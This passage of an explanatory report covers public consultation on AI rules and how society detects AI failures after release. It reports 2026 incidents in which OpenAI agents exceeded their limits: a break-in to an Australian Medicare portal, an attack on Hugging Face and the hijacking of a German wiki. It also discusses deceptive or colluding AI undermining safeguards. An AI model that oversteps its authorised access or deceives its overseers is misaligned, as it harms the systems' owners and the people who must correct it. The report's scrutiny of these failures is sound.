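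Huang and colleagues did not directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025), a later paper on writing and testing constitutions, notes that nobody had yet investigated how closely a model trained this way follows any particular principle. The public also did not decide what the model should do when two principles conflict. If the friendliest answer is not the most honest one, the model's training on raters' judgments of helpfulness may influence which answer it gives.

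### Consensus and what it leaves out

Caputo welcomes the experiment as a step towards more democratic alignment but objects that it amounts to majority rule, because the principles most participants chose would govern everyone. The scoring formula partly addresses this objection, since a majority in one group couldn't impose a rule that the other group rejected.

But the formula protects only groups that the software detects from voting records. Suppose a rule would make a chatbot harder for blind people to use, and blind people make up a tenth of both opinion groups. If all of them oppose the rule and everyone else supports it, the rule scores $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$ and easily qualifies. The formula also lets small groups block rules but not pass them alone, so a group that needs a particular protection still has to persuade most members of every other group to vote for it.

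Most statements weren't divisive. A typical one had about seven supporters for every opponent, which Huang and colleagues take as a sign that Americans largely agree about how chatbots should behave. They may agree less about particular cases. Nearly everyone can support a rule that AI should be unbiased, yet disagree about whether a given answer on abortion is biased. Requiring about 85% support in both groups also removes most of the disputes over the principles themselves. The resulting constitution records what the public agrees on, but is less useful on the questions where a developer most needs outside judgment.

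### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

In 2023 OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments with democratic methods of setting rules for AI. Two years later it ran its own exercise, which it describes in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, roughly a third of them in the United States. They had to be able to read English but could explain their choices in their native language.

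OpenAI's participants saw between 5 and 20 invented requests on sensitive subjects, each with four possible answers, and ranked the answers by their own preferences. One answer came from GPT-4o, and OpenAI generated the other three to represent different views of what makes a good answer. Participants also explained their rankings and wrote criteria for judging answers, but unlike Anthropic's participants, they didn't discuss principles.

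OpenAI tested whether these preferences matched its Model Spec, which participants hadn't been asked to read, by having its GPT-5 Thinking model rank the same answers according to the Spec. The two sets of rankings agreed about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and lower on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

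The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the Spec. OpenAI acknowledges that the model had been trained on data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore reflect what the model had learned about people's preferences in general.

OpenAI tried two methods of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, an AI model looked for patterns, drafted changes to the Spec and tested whether they brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as that participants would want a chatbot to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent. But OpenAI hopes to ask far more people in future, and one researcher can't read the views of a million people.

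OpenAI's internal reviewers then decided which proposals to adopt. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the results, describes three decisions:

| Proposal | Decision |
|---|---|
| Make clear that political content for a broad audience is allowed, whatever the topic, candidate or party, unless it exploits the traits of a person or group to manipulate them | Adopted |
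| Allow more political content tailored to particular people or groups | Refused, because of the risk of large-scale political targeting |
| Allow erotica for consenting adults | Postponed until OpenAI had done more research and product work on safeguards |

The adopted change clarified an existing rule. Many participants supported the other two proposals, but OpenAI refused one of them. It delayed the other, which was to allow erotica for adults, although it had already intended to do this.

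### Who should have the last word?

The refusal is a good test of whether such exercises should bind the developer. Someone who ranks four answers to one request may reasonably prefer the most persuasive letter to an undecided neighbour without deciding whether a company should supply millions of such letters during an election campaign. OpenAI gave this as a reason for caution, and the experiment in which AI models out-persuaded champion debaters suggests the risk is real. If the survey had been binding, participants would have settled whether the company should supply persuasion on that scale without being properly asked about it.

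But OpenAI, which made this decision, had also chosen the requests, generated the answers, built the system that interpreted the Spec and drafted the proposals. Its reviewers weighed the public's preferences against safety policy, product changes already under way and practical limits on deployment. OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals to check that it had understood them correctly. It admits that the people it consults may not see such a heavily automated process as legitimate.

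The choice of questions may matter more than the power to veto answers. OpenAI's participants could reject an answer about politics, but ranking answers gave them no way to challenge training and launch decisions like those behind the April 2025 update. Anthropic's participants had more freedom because they could write their own statements, but researchers decided which statements were relevant. A developer can defend such limits as practical, since a thousand members of the public can't redesign its training methods. But under these limits, the public can only comment on a product whose main features the company has already settled.

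### Criteria written by the crowd

In January 2026, OpenAI published more of its participants' writing in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which contains about 15,000 criteria for answers to 986 requests. Some criteria came from the researchers and others from the participants, who rated criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). For a question on whether a universal basic income would help the American economy, one criterion was to give arguments on both sides and another was to reach a clear, one-sided conclusion.

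The collection has a full version that preserves such conflicts and a shorter one with up to four highly rated, supposedly compatible criteria for each request. To test whether the criteria captured what people wanted, the researchers asked 982 people to rank new answers to 140 of the requests. When two answers had different scores, people preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's average ranking on more of the pairs, about 75%. This makes sense if people disagree, because a single score for each answer can't match everyone's choice.

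Unlike bare rankings, written criteria let readers see why one answer beat another and argue with the reason. In one example, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". The short list of criteria requires a neutral tone that avoids personal opinions, but also requires the chatbot to affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A parent with conservative religious beliefs would be unlikely to consider that neutral. Hitzig and colleagues warn that the short list often reflects the dominant views in their sample. They suggest that anyone who objects to a criterion can remove it and check whether the comparison between models changes.

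They used the scores to compare versions of GPT-5. They present the scores as a diagnostic tool and warn that a higher score isn't always better. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI still describes collective alignment as one of its ways of gathering public feedback.

### How much depends on who is asked

A developer that accepts the public's judgment still has to choose which people to consult. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, studied how much this choice matters. They recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries from an online pool of paid participants. The group included samples matched to the British and American populations by age, gender and ethnicity. Each person described their values and what they wanted from AI, then typically held six conversations: two on any subject, two on something important to them and two on something controversial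 where they lived. Up to four of the study's 21 models answered each opening message, and participants rated the answers on a scale from "terrible" to "perfect".

The models' ranking varied with the participants and the subject of conversation. Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States. One version of Llama fell seven places in Asia, and one version of Mistral rose seven places in Africa. A small open model called Zephyr did well in controversial conversations but not in unguided ones, while Claude 2 did the reverse. Some of these differences may have little to do with culture, because participants chose their own topics and most regions included only a few countries.

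Kirk and colleagues next simulated letting different groups choose one model for everybody. Groups of 10 or 20 were more likely than groups of 100 to choose a model that the wider population rated poorly. When only men chose, the result tended to be worse for everyone else. In the American sample, groups of 100 white people seemed to choose models with higher average ratings across the whole population than representative groups of 100 did, but those models were worse for people who weren't white. A developer that checked only the average would have concluded that the less representative groups had chosen better.

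Even the most popular model among Americans won at most 45% of the time when shown with three others. Picking at random would give 25%, so people agreed to some extent, but they chose a different model more than half the time. The models were from 2023 and had instructions to keep answers to 50 words, so the rankings themselves are out of date.

The study is also relevant to the complaint that survey questions are too abstract for people with little experience of the choices involved. Participants' stated priorities correlated only weakly with the reasons they gave for choosing particular answers. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the task's design may partly explain this weak correlation. If people's stated priorities do differ from their reasons for choosing answers, a constitution based on their general statements could produce a chatbot that they would rate poorly.

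When people's ratings conflict with their stated principles, either could better reflect what they value. Someone who says that honesty matters and then prefers a flattering answer may have misjudged their own tastes, or may have given in to flattery against their better judgment. Researchers could show people the conflict and ask which judgment they stand by.

### Group statements written by an AI mediator

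Surveys collect opinions that people formed separately, while participants in a deliberation hear other views and can change their minds before answering. Kirk and colleagues note that deliberation may produce different results from asking people one at a time. Deliberation is slow, and skilled human mediators can't work with thousands of groups at once.

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler and colleagues (2024) trained a language model to do part of a mediator's job. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate agreement comes from free and reasoned discussion. Small groups of people in Britain wrote down their opinions on subjects such as Brexit, immigration and the minimum wage. The model drafted a statement that the whole group might endorse, then revised it in response to participants'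 criticisms.

In experiments with 5,734 people, Tessler and colleagues found that participants preferred the model's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer, more informative and less biased. Groups were also less divided afterwards, which didn't happen when members only read one another's opinions. The revised statements prominently included dissenting views, so the model wasn't just repeating the majority's position. The groups discussed public policy rather than AI, but a developer could use the same procedure to draft rules for a chatbot.

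This would make an AI system part of the process meant to check AI systems. The Habermas Machine also learned from human approval. Tessler and colleagues used a reward model to train it to maximise the group's ratings of its statements, and much the same method produces sycophantic chatbots. People may approve of a statement because it offers a real compromise or because it is too vague to object to. Everyone in a divided group might endorse "immigration should be fair and well managed" without having agreed on anything. Participants found the statements informative, but this is only weak evidence that they weren't vague, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments also described a flattering chatbot as objective.

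The mediator might also steer the group. When participants agree more after reading its statement, they may have found common ground or may have moved towards the model's bias. Comparison with groups that only exchanged opinions shows that the mediator had an effect, but not whether that effect was neutral. Human mediators have biases too, and participants could criticise the drafts and reject the result. But a single model used everywhere could push thousands of groups in the same direction, whereas a human mediator influences only a few. An organiser could test for this by having models from several developers mediate similar groups and comparing the groups' conclusions.

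Other critics doubt that the purpose of deliberation is to produce better statements. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* praises the experiment but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. On this view, people gain something from learning to listen to their opponents that a well-written compromise can't give them. There is still little evidence on either side. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* observes that researchers have speculated about language models in deliberation far more than they have tested them.

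### Repeated surveys and standing bodies

A single survey can't track changing opinions, so the Collective Intelligence Project consults people around the world every other month in a series called Global Dialogues. Each round combines survey questions with an online discussion run partly by AI. The organisation's *2025 Global Dialogues Index* reports that more than 6,000 people in 70 countries had taken part in seven rounds. Its annual review, *Democracy and AI*, gives six rounds and more than 10,000 people for the same year. The lower figure fits better with the roughly 1,000 participants the organisation reports for one round.

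A random sample of 1,000 people can estimate overall opinion with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. But 1,000 people from 70 countries is an average of 14 per country, and the margin for a group that small is about 26 points, so the results can't show what people in any one country want. A larger sample would fix that, but it would still leave out people who never join online surveys, as did all the consultations that recruited this way.

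The wording of survey findings also matters. The index reports that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. In the annual review, 58% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than local representatives could. These claims differ because someone can expect a machine to make better decisions and still want a person they can vote out to make them. A developer that used the first claim to justify giving its chatbot more authority might badly misread the public.

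Other results are more directly useful to developers. In the index, 44.5% of people said that talking to AI had made them more certain of their beliefs, while only 4.8% said it had made them less certain. About 87% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on AI. Researchers can use such answers to find harms that individual ratings miss, although people may be poor judges of how AI has affected them.

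The Collective Intelligence Project also turns public priorities into tests that developers can run on their models. In one project, about 1,000 American liberals, moderates and conservatives helped produce 400 prompts and 107 criteria for political bias, with more than 70% agreement across the groups. The organisation says its tests influenced model tuning and release planning in 2025, but its review doesn't name any model that a developer changed or delayed. The organisation lists Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft Research among its partners. Working with developers gives it access, but may make it harder to publish findings that embarrass them.

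For 2026, it planned to follow the same people over time and make Global Dialogues permanent. By 2027 it wants governments and AI companies to use the results when deciding whether to release or buy a system. That would still be a regular survey rather than a standing body, such as a citizens' panel with randomly chosen members who serve for a year or two.

The three formats suit different tasks. A quick survey can show whether most users dislike a proposed rule. It works badly for questions such as whether to allow erotica, where OpenAI concedes that participants didn't weigh adults' freedom against children's safety or emotional reliance. A deliberative assembly could hear evidence on both sides over several days, but it would usually disband before the developer acted on its advice. Months later, a standing panel could ask the developer what it had changed and whether the model behaved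 differently.

A panel has its own weaknesses. Its members would gradually learn more about AI than the public they represent, and might grow close to the company whose staff brief them. Replacing members regularly would help, as would funding and expert advice from someone other than the developer. The panel wouldn't need to write the rules itself, but it could set some of its own questions, see test results before a launch, and require the company to publish a reason whenever it rejected the panel's advice. Even those limited powers would depend on the company's consent unless a law guaranteed them.

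## Society as the last check: users, press, courts and regulators

A citizens' panel has only the powers that a company or a legislature gives it. Newspapers, courts and regulators can object without a developer's permission, and developers count on them to do so. OpenAI has cited such objections as one reason to release AI systems early, while the systems are still fairly weak.

### The argument for gradual release

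OpenAI releases a series of systems, each somewhat more capable than the last, and uses what it learns from one to make the next safer. It calls this policy iterative deployment. *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes it as preparation for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do any mental work as well as a person. If powerful AI arrives in steps, people and governments have time to understand it, adapt the economy and pass laws. They can also work out what they want while mistakes still do little harm.

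OpenAI's later statement, *How we think about safety and alignment*, argues that releasing AI systems helps safety because laboratory tests can't reproduce everything people will do with a product. The company once expected AGI to arrive in a sudden jump, which meant treating early systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to require, so it at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects steady progress, so it thinks the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one.

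Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected to this account. According to Fortune (2025), he accused the company of rewriting its history and argued that its statement favours release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. The disagreement is about the burden of proof. A developer that learns about harm mainly by releasing a system gets the evidence against release after people have been exposed to it.

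OpenAI accepts that iterative deployment has limits. It foresees models whose risks outweigh their benefits, and says it might test these in secure settings or offer them only to trusted users. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* adds that nobody should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to control them. Iterative deployment is therefore a policy for systems whose faults society can notice and survive, and a developer has to judge before deployment whether a new system is one of these.

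Society can correct a fault after release only if people notice the harm, report it and trace it to the system responsible, and someone with the power to act learns of it while the damage can still be undone. All this happened within days when OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025. The best-known failures of 2026 involved agents, AI systems that carry out tasks such as browsing websites and running programs, and whose mistakes may never appear on a user's screen.

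### Twelve weeks from breach to warning

In June 2026, OpenAI asked an agent to research medical spending, and the agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent used an unreleased model without the usual safeguards. It obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

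Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the first three months from emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament at a senator's request. The dates below are Australian.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent enters the portal (still 18 June in the United States) | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
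| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at Services Australia, which runs Medicare, find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute find out | 92 |
| Late September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese tells the public | About 97 |
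| 6 October | An OpenAI executive answers questions in parliament | 109 |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a rapid review | 144 |

Apparently nobody knew about the Medicare breach for the first 54 days. The agency that owned the portal hadn't noticed an intruder, and OpenAI found the breach only because it was searching old records after a more conspicuous attack on the technology company Hugging Face. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at the October hearing that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

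OpenAI then knew about the breach for 29 days without telling the Australian government. Kwon said the company had wanted to establish more of the facts first. In KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’*, he adds that staff saw the breach as a technical matter and so wanted to contact their technical counterparts. OpenAI may have had an easier way to raise it, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, met Australia's deputy prime minister about a week before the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

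The government then took nine days to inform its own leaders. Services Australia rated the incident low-impact and focused on confirming and fixing the weakness, which was a reasonable priority. But the AI Safety Institute, a government body set up earlier that year, wasn't involved until a minister's adviser asked whether anyone had told it. The adviser explained that people would later ask when the institute had found out.

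Officials also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Services Australia's head of information security wrote that he would seek an agreement that OpenAI publish nothing without the agency's consent. A victim may have good reasons to delay, such as fixing a weakness before other attackers learn of it. But an institution embarrassed by a breach also has an interest in controlling the news, so the public can't always rely on victims to disclose them.

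OpenAI changed its practices afterwards. Kwon told the hearing that the company now monitors models in real time during tests and will notify victims before it fully understands what happened. It had reported a later hack to the New South Wales state government within 48 hours. By then it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day to search its records. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the search went back to November 2025.

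Only the developer can carry out such a search, because only it has the records. Anthropic told the same hearing that it had reviewed hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no unauthorised access to Australian government systems. That may well be true, but Australians have no independent way to check it.

The agent reached a public website during an internal evaluation, before OpenAI had released the model or society had any opportunity to examine it. OpenAI and the government therefore learned something from the breach, but nothing about the benefits of gradual release. Albanese and his deputy described the direct effects as minor. A supporter of iterative deployment could therefore see the breach as a lesson learned with little harm, while agents were still fairly limited.

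### Who noticed the other failures

The attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, came to light much faster. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents carried out the attack on 11–13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face could see that it had been attacked, and OpenAI had the records to trace the attack to its agents. In late August, two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published their own reports alongside OpenAI's.

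A third case became public through the press. Fortune (2026) reports that a swarm of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees. In Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*, the company accepts that it needs to disclose more and says the industry has no clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

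In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. In the company's own tests, the model hadn't reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

| Failure | Who noticed first | How the public learned of it | When the public learned | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face attack | The victim | The victim's announcement | 3 days after the attack ended | OpenAI searched its records and found other breaches |
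| German wiki | OpenAI employees, by their own account | A Reuters investigation | Weeks after employees knew | OpenAI promised to disclose more |
| Medicare breach | OpenAI, while reviewing old records | A government announcement | About 14 weeks after the breach | OpenAI added monitoring, and Australia planned a new law |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's testers | A newspaper report | Before any release | OpenAI shelved the model |

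Ordinary users weren't the first to notice any of these failures. They could see the GPT-4o update's flattery in the answers they read, but an agent's actions mostly show up in the records of its developer and the websites it visits. So thumbs-down buttons and complaints on social media offer little protection against a misbehaving agent. Victims that monitor their own systems, employees who are willing to talk and reporters who can check the story offer more.

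The GPT-6.1 Astra decision suggests that a developer can sometimes find a serious fault without testing its product on the public. It was also the least disruptive of the four corrections, since no customer depended on the model yet. OpenAI made the decision after two months of bad publicity about agents that had exceeded their limits. That publicity may have made its staff test for this fault more carefully and its executives more willing to act on the result, but internal testing might have led to the same decision without it. The public evidence isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

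One noticed failure can also expose many others. The Hugging Face attack led OpenAI to search its records, and it found the Medicare breach and incidents at many other organisations. This is a strong argument for outside scrutiny, because one alert victim prompted a review that no regulator had ordered. But Australia learned of its breach partly by luck, since OpenAI might not have begun its review if the agents had attacked only websites that nobody was watching closely.

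Damage is sometimes easy to undo, but not always. The Medicare agent deleted nothing, and Services Australia could take the portal offline. But a developer that has published a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) can't recall the copies people have downloaded. And if the families suing OpenAI over deaths are right about what ChatGPT did, later improvements to the model came too late for their relatives.

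Gradual harms are harder still to correct. If a chatbot made millions of people slightly more certain of what they already believed, nobody would have an incident to report and no single conversation would look alarming. Qiu and colleagues couldn't establish a related effect even with a large public record of conversations. Newspapers and courts would have less to work with, since they usually start with a particular event and victim.

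### What the law lets outsiders see and stop

OpenAI could choose whether to report the Medicare breach. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged this in parliament and said they would welcome a legal duty to report, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The Australian government plans to introduce such a law in 2027. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes a regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents quickly or for refusing independent checks of their models. The government is also considering a new offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model's harmful conduct.

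Much of this remains undecided. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the review's recommendation that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with time limits, which is weaker than the prime minister's description. The government published the recommendations but withheld the findings behind them, apparently for national security reasons. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test models and investigate incidents.

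Existing powers are of little use if nobody invokes them. Head Topics reports that the Australian Federal Police hadn't opened an investigation into the breach because nobody had formally reported a crime.

A duty to report can also discourage companies from looking for incidents if the law punishes them for what they disclose. OpenAI faced a parliamentary hearing because it had searched its records and then told Australia what it found. A company that never searched would have had nothing to report. Australia is expected to give some protection from penalties to companies that report in time, which would help. Lawmakers could go further by requiring developers to monitor their agents and letting inspectors check the records.

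New York's RAISE Act, a law on the most capable AI models, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and to report safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred. If a similar rule had covered the Medicare breach, Australia would have heard about it by mid-August instead of 10 September. The rule wouldn't have shortened the first 54 days, because the 72 hours start only when the company determines that an incident has occurred. A breach with such minor effects might not have counted as a reportable incident.

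The European Union can do more to stop a model. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include the models behind chatbots. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall one. It can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers of the most capable models must report serious incidents to regulators, but regulators must protect business secrets, so the public may see little until the Commission acts. It's less clear how far these powers cover a model that its developer uses only internally, as OpenAI did in the Medicare case.

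Illinois has turned to audits. An auditor can look for faults that no victim has noticed and no employee has reported, which would address the longest delay in the Medicare case. The public learns more from an audit if it can read more of the report, and if the auditor can see records from internal tests as well as from released products.

The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside auditors, internal controls and a committee of each company's board. Six companies signed it, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but it's voluntary and has no legal force. Journalists and shareholders can hold the companies to their promise, but the accord doesn't give anyone the power to inspect a model or stop its release.

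Courts can compel a company to hand over documents that regulators and reporters may never see, but they act slowly. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o before any court ruled on whether the model had contributed to a death.

### Checks that fail together

OpenAI doesn't expect any one safeguard to be enough. It describes its approach as layers of defence, all of which would have to fail before an accident could happen. Engineers use the same idea in nuclear power and aviation. It works well when the layers fail for different reasons.

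*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) shows how much the benefit of multiple safeguards depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a developer has ten safeguards, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail in the same cases, the chance that all ten fail is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

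Dung and Mai considered seven ways of aligning an AI system and seven conditions that might make them fail. They judged that RLHF could fail under five of the conditions, for instance when a system is deceptive from early in training, or when judging a task is about as hard as doing it. Training on AI feedback and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model could both fail under the same five conditions, and also if the AI systems involved colluded. These three methods are also the cheapest to use with current models, but because they share so many failure conditions, a developer who combines them may get less extra safety than the number of layers suggests.

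Other combinations look better in theory. Debate between AI systems might expose a deceptive model, while a technique that changes a model's internal activity might still work when people can't judge the answers. Dung and Mai judge that these two together cover every condition except one, in which training generalises badly to new situations. They stress that their analysis is exploratory, and the verdicts are their judgments rather than measurements. They deliberately left out monitoring and regulation, which they consider promising additions because these work so differently from training.

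It is unclear how much paid raters, a company's testers and the public differ in the faults they miss. Suppose each group misses one serious fault in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, all three miss the same fault once in a thousand cases. Now suppose half of each group's misses are faults that look fine to everybody, and the other half are unrelated. All three then miss about one fault in twenty, fifty times as many. Adding a fourth group of people barely changes that figure, because almost all the remaining faults are ones that nobody would recognise.

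Flattery could be such a fault, since both paid raters and GPT-4o's trial users seemed to like it. Persuasive false claims like those in Hackenburg and colleagues' study could be another. Journalists, judges and legislators also use chatbots, and nothing in their professional training makes them immune to either.

Institutions have some protections that individual raters lack. A court hears from both sides and can question witnesses under oath. A reporter can compare a company's statement with what its employees say. Above all, institutions can examine what a system did, while a rater usually judges only how an answer reads. Hugging Face had evidence of an attack on its own systems, so it didn't need to decide whether an agent's explanation sounded honest. Someone who doubts a chatbot's medical advice can look at what happened to the patients who followed it.

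This suggests choosing new checks based on the kind of evidence they use, even if each is less accurate than another panel of raters. Automatic alarms, records kept by the websites that agents visit, and follow-up studies of users' health don't depend on anyone liking an answer. People must still decide which outcomes count as harm. That is easy when a portal has been breached, but much harder when people are pleased with how a system has changed them. In that case, more records of what happened wouldn't settle whether the change was harmful.

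### If institutions need people less

A public that sees a problem clearly still needs the power to make institutions respond. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that AI could weaken this power even if no system rebels or breaks a rule.

They start by observing that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests because people control them directly, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and because these systems depend on people to keep running. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create it and pass it on. A government that neglects its citizens too badly may face strikes, emigration or falling revenue, even between elections.

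If AI systems can do people's work more cheaply, institutions will need people less. A company that replaces its staff no longer has to worry about resignations. A government that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens prosper. Political scientists have similarly argued that states funded by oil revenue can ignore their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

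Kulveit and colleagues add that these changes could reinforce one another. Companies that grow rich from AI could use their wealth to influence laws, while AI-written news and entertainment could shape what voters object to. Each step might look sensible to whoever takes it, since a firm that refuses to automate may lose to one that automates. They think humans could permanently lose influence as a result. No single event in this process would give journalists a scandal to report or courts a case to hear.

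Critics can point out that people don't lose political power simply because nobody needs their work. Pensioners do little paid work, yet they vote in large numbers and governments are careful not to offend them. People could also own shares in AI companies, or governments could tax the companies and divide the proceeds among the public. And AI might strengthen oversight, for example by helping a small newspaper search thousands of pages that it could never have afforded to pay staff to read.

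A defender of the argument could reply that pensioners' votes are safe partly because the state still depends on the cooperation of everyone else. If hardly anyone's work mattered, only law and custom would protect the vote, and AI systems might be drafting and enforcing the law. No society has been in that position, so both sides are extrapolating.

The Australian inquiry shows both kinds of pressure at an early stage. While the government was investigating OpenAI, it wanted American AI companies to invest in the country. Security agencies had urged it to let the companies train models there to give Australia "access and influence" over leading systems. But the government refused to exempt the companies from copyright law and promised penalties for future breaches. It was answering to a wary public, with 44% of Australians seeing AI mainly as a risk and 17% as an opportunity in an August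 survey cited by The Straits Times.

Australia in 2026 still depends on its citizens for nearly everything, so Kulveit and colleagues would expect it to respond as it did. Their prediction applies once that dependence has faded. They recommend measuring human influence over the economy, culture and government before then, so that people can notice a decline while they can still reverse it.
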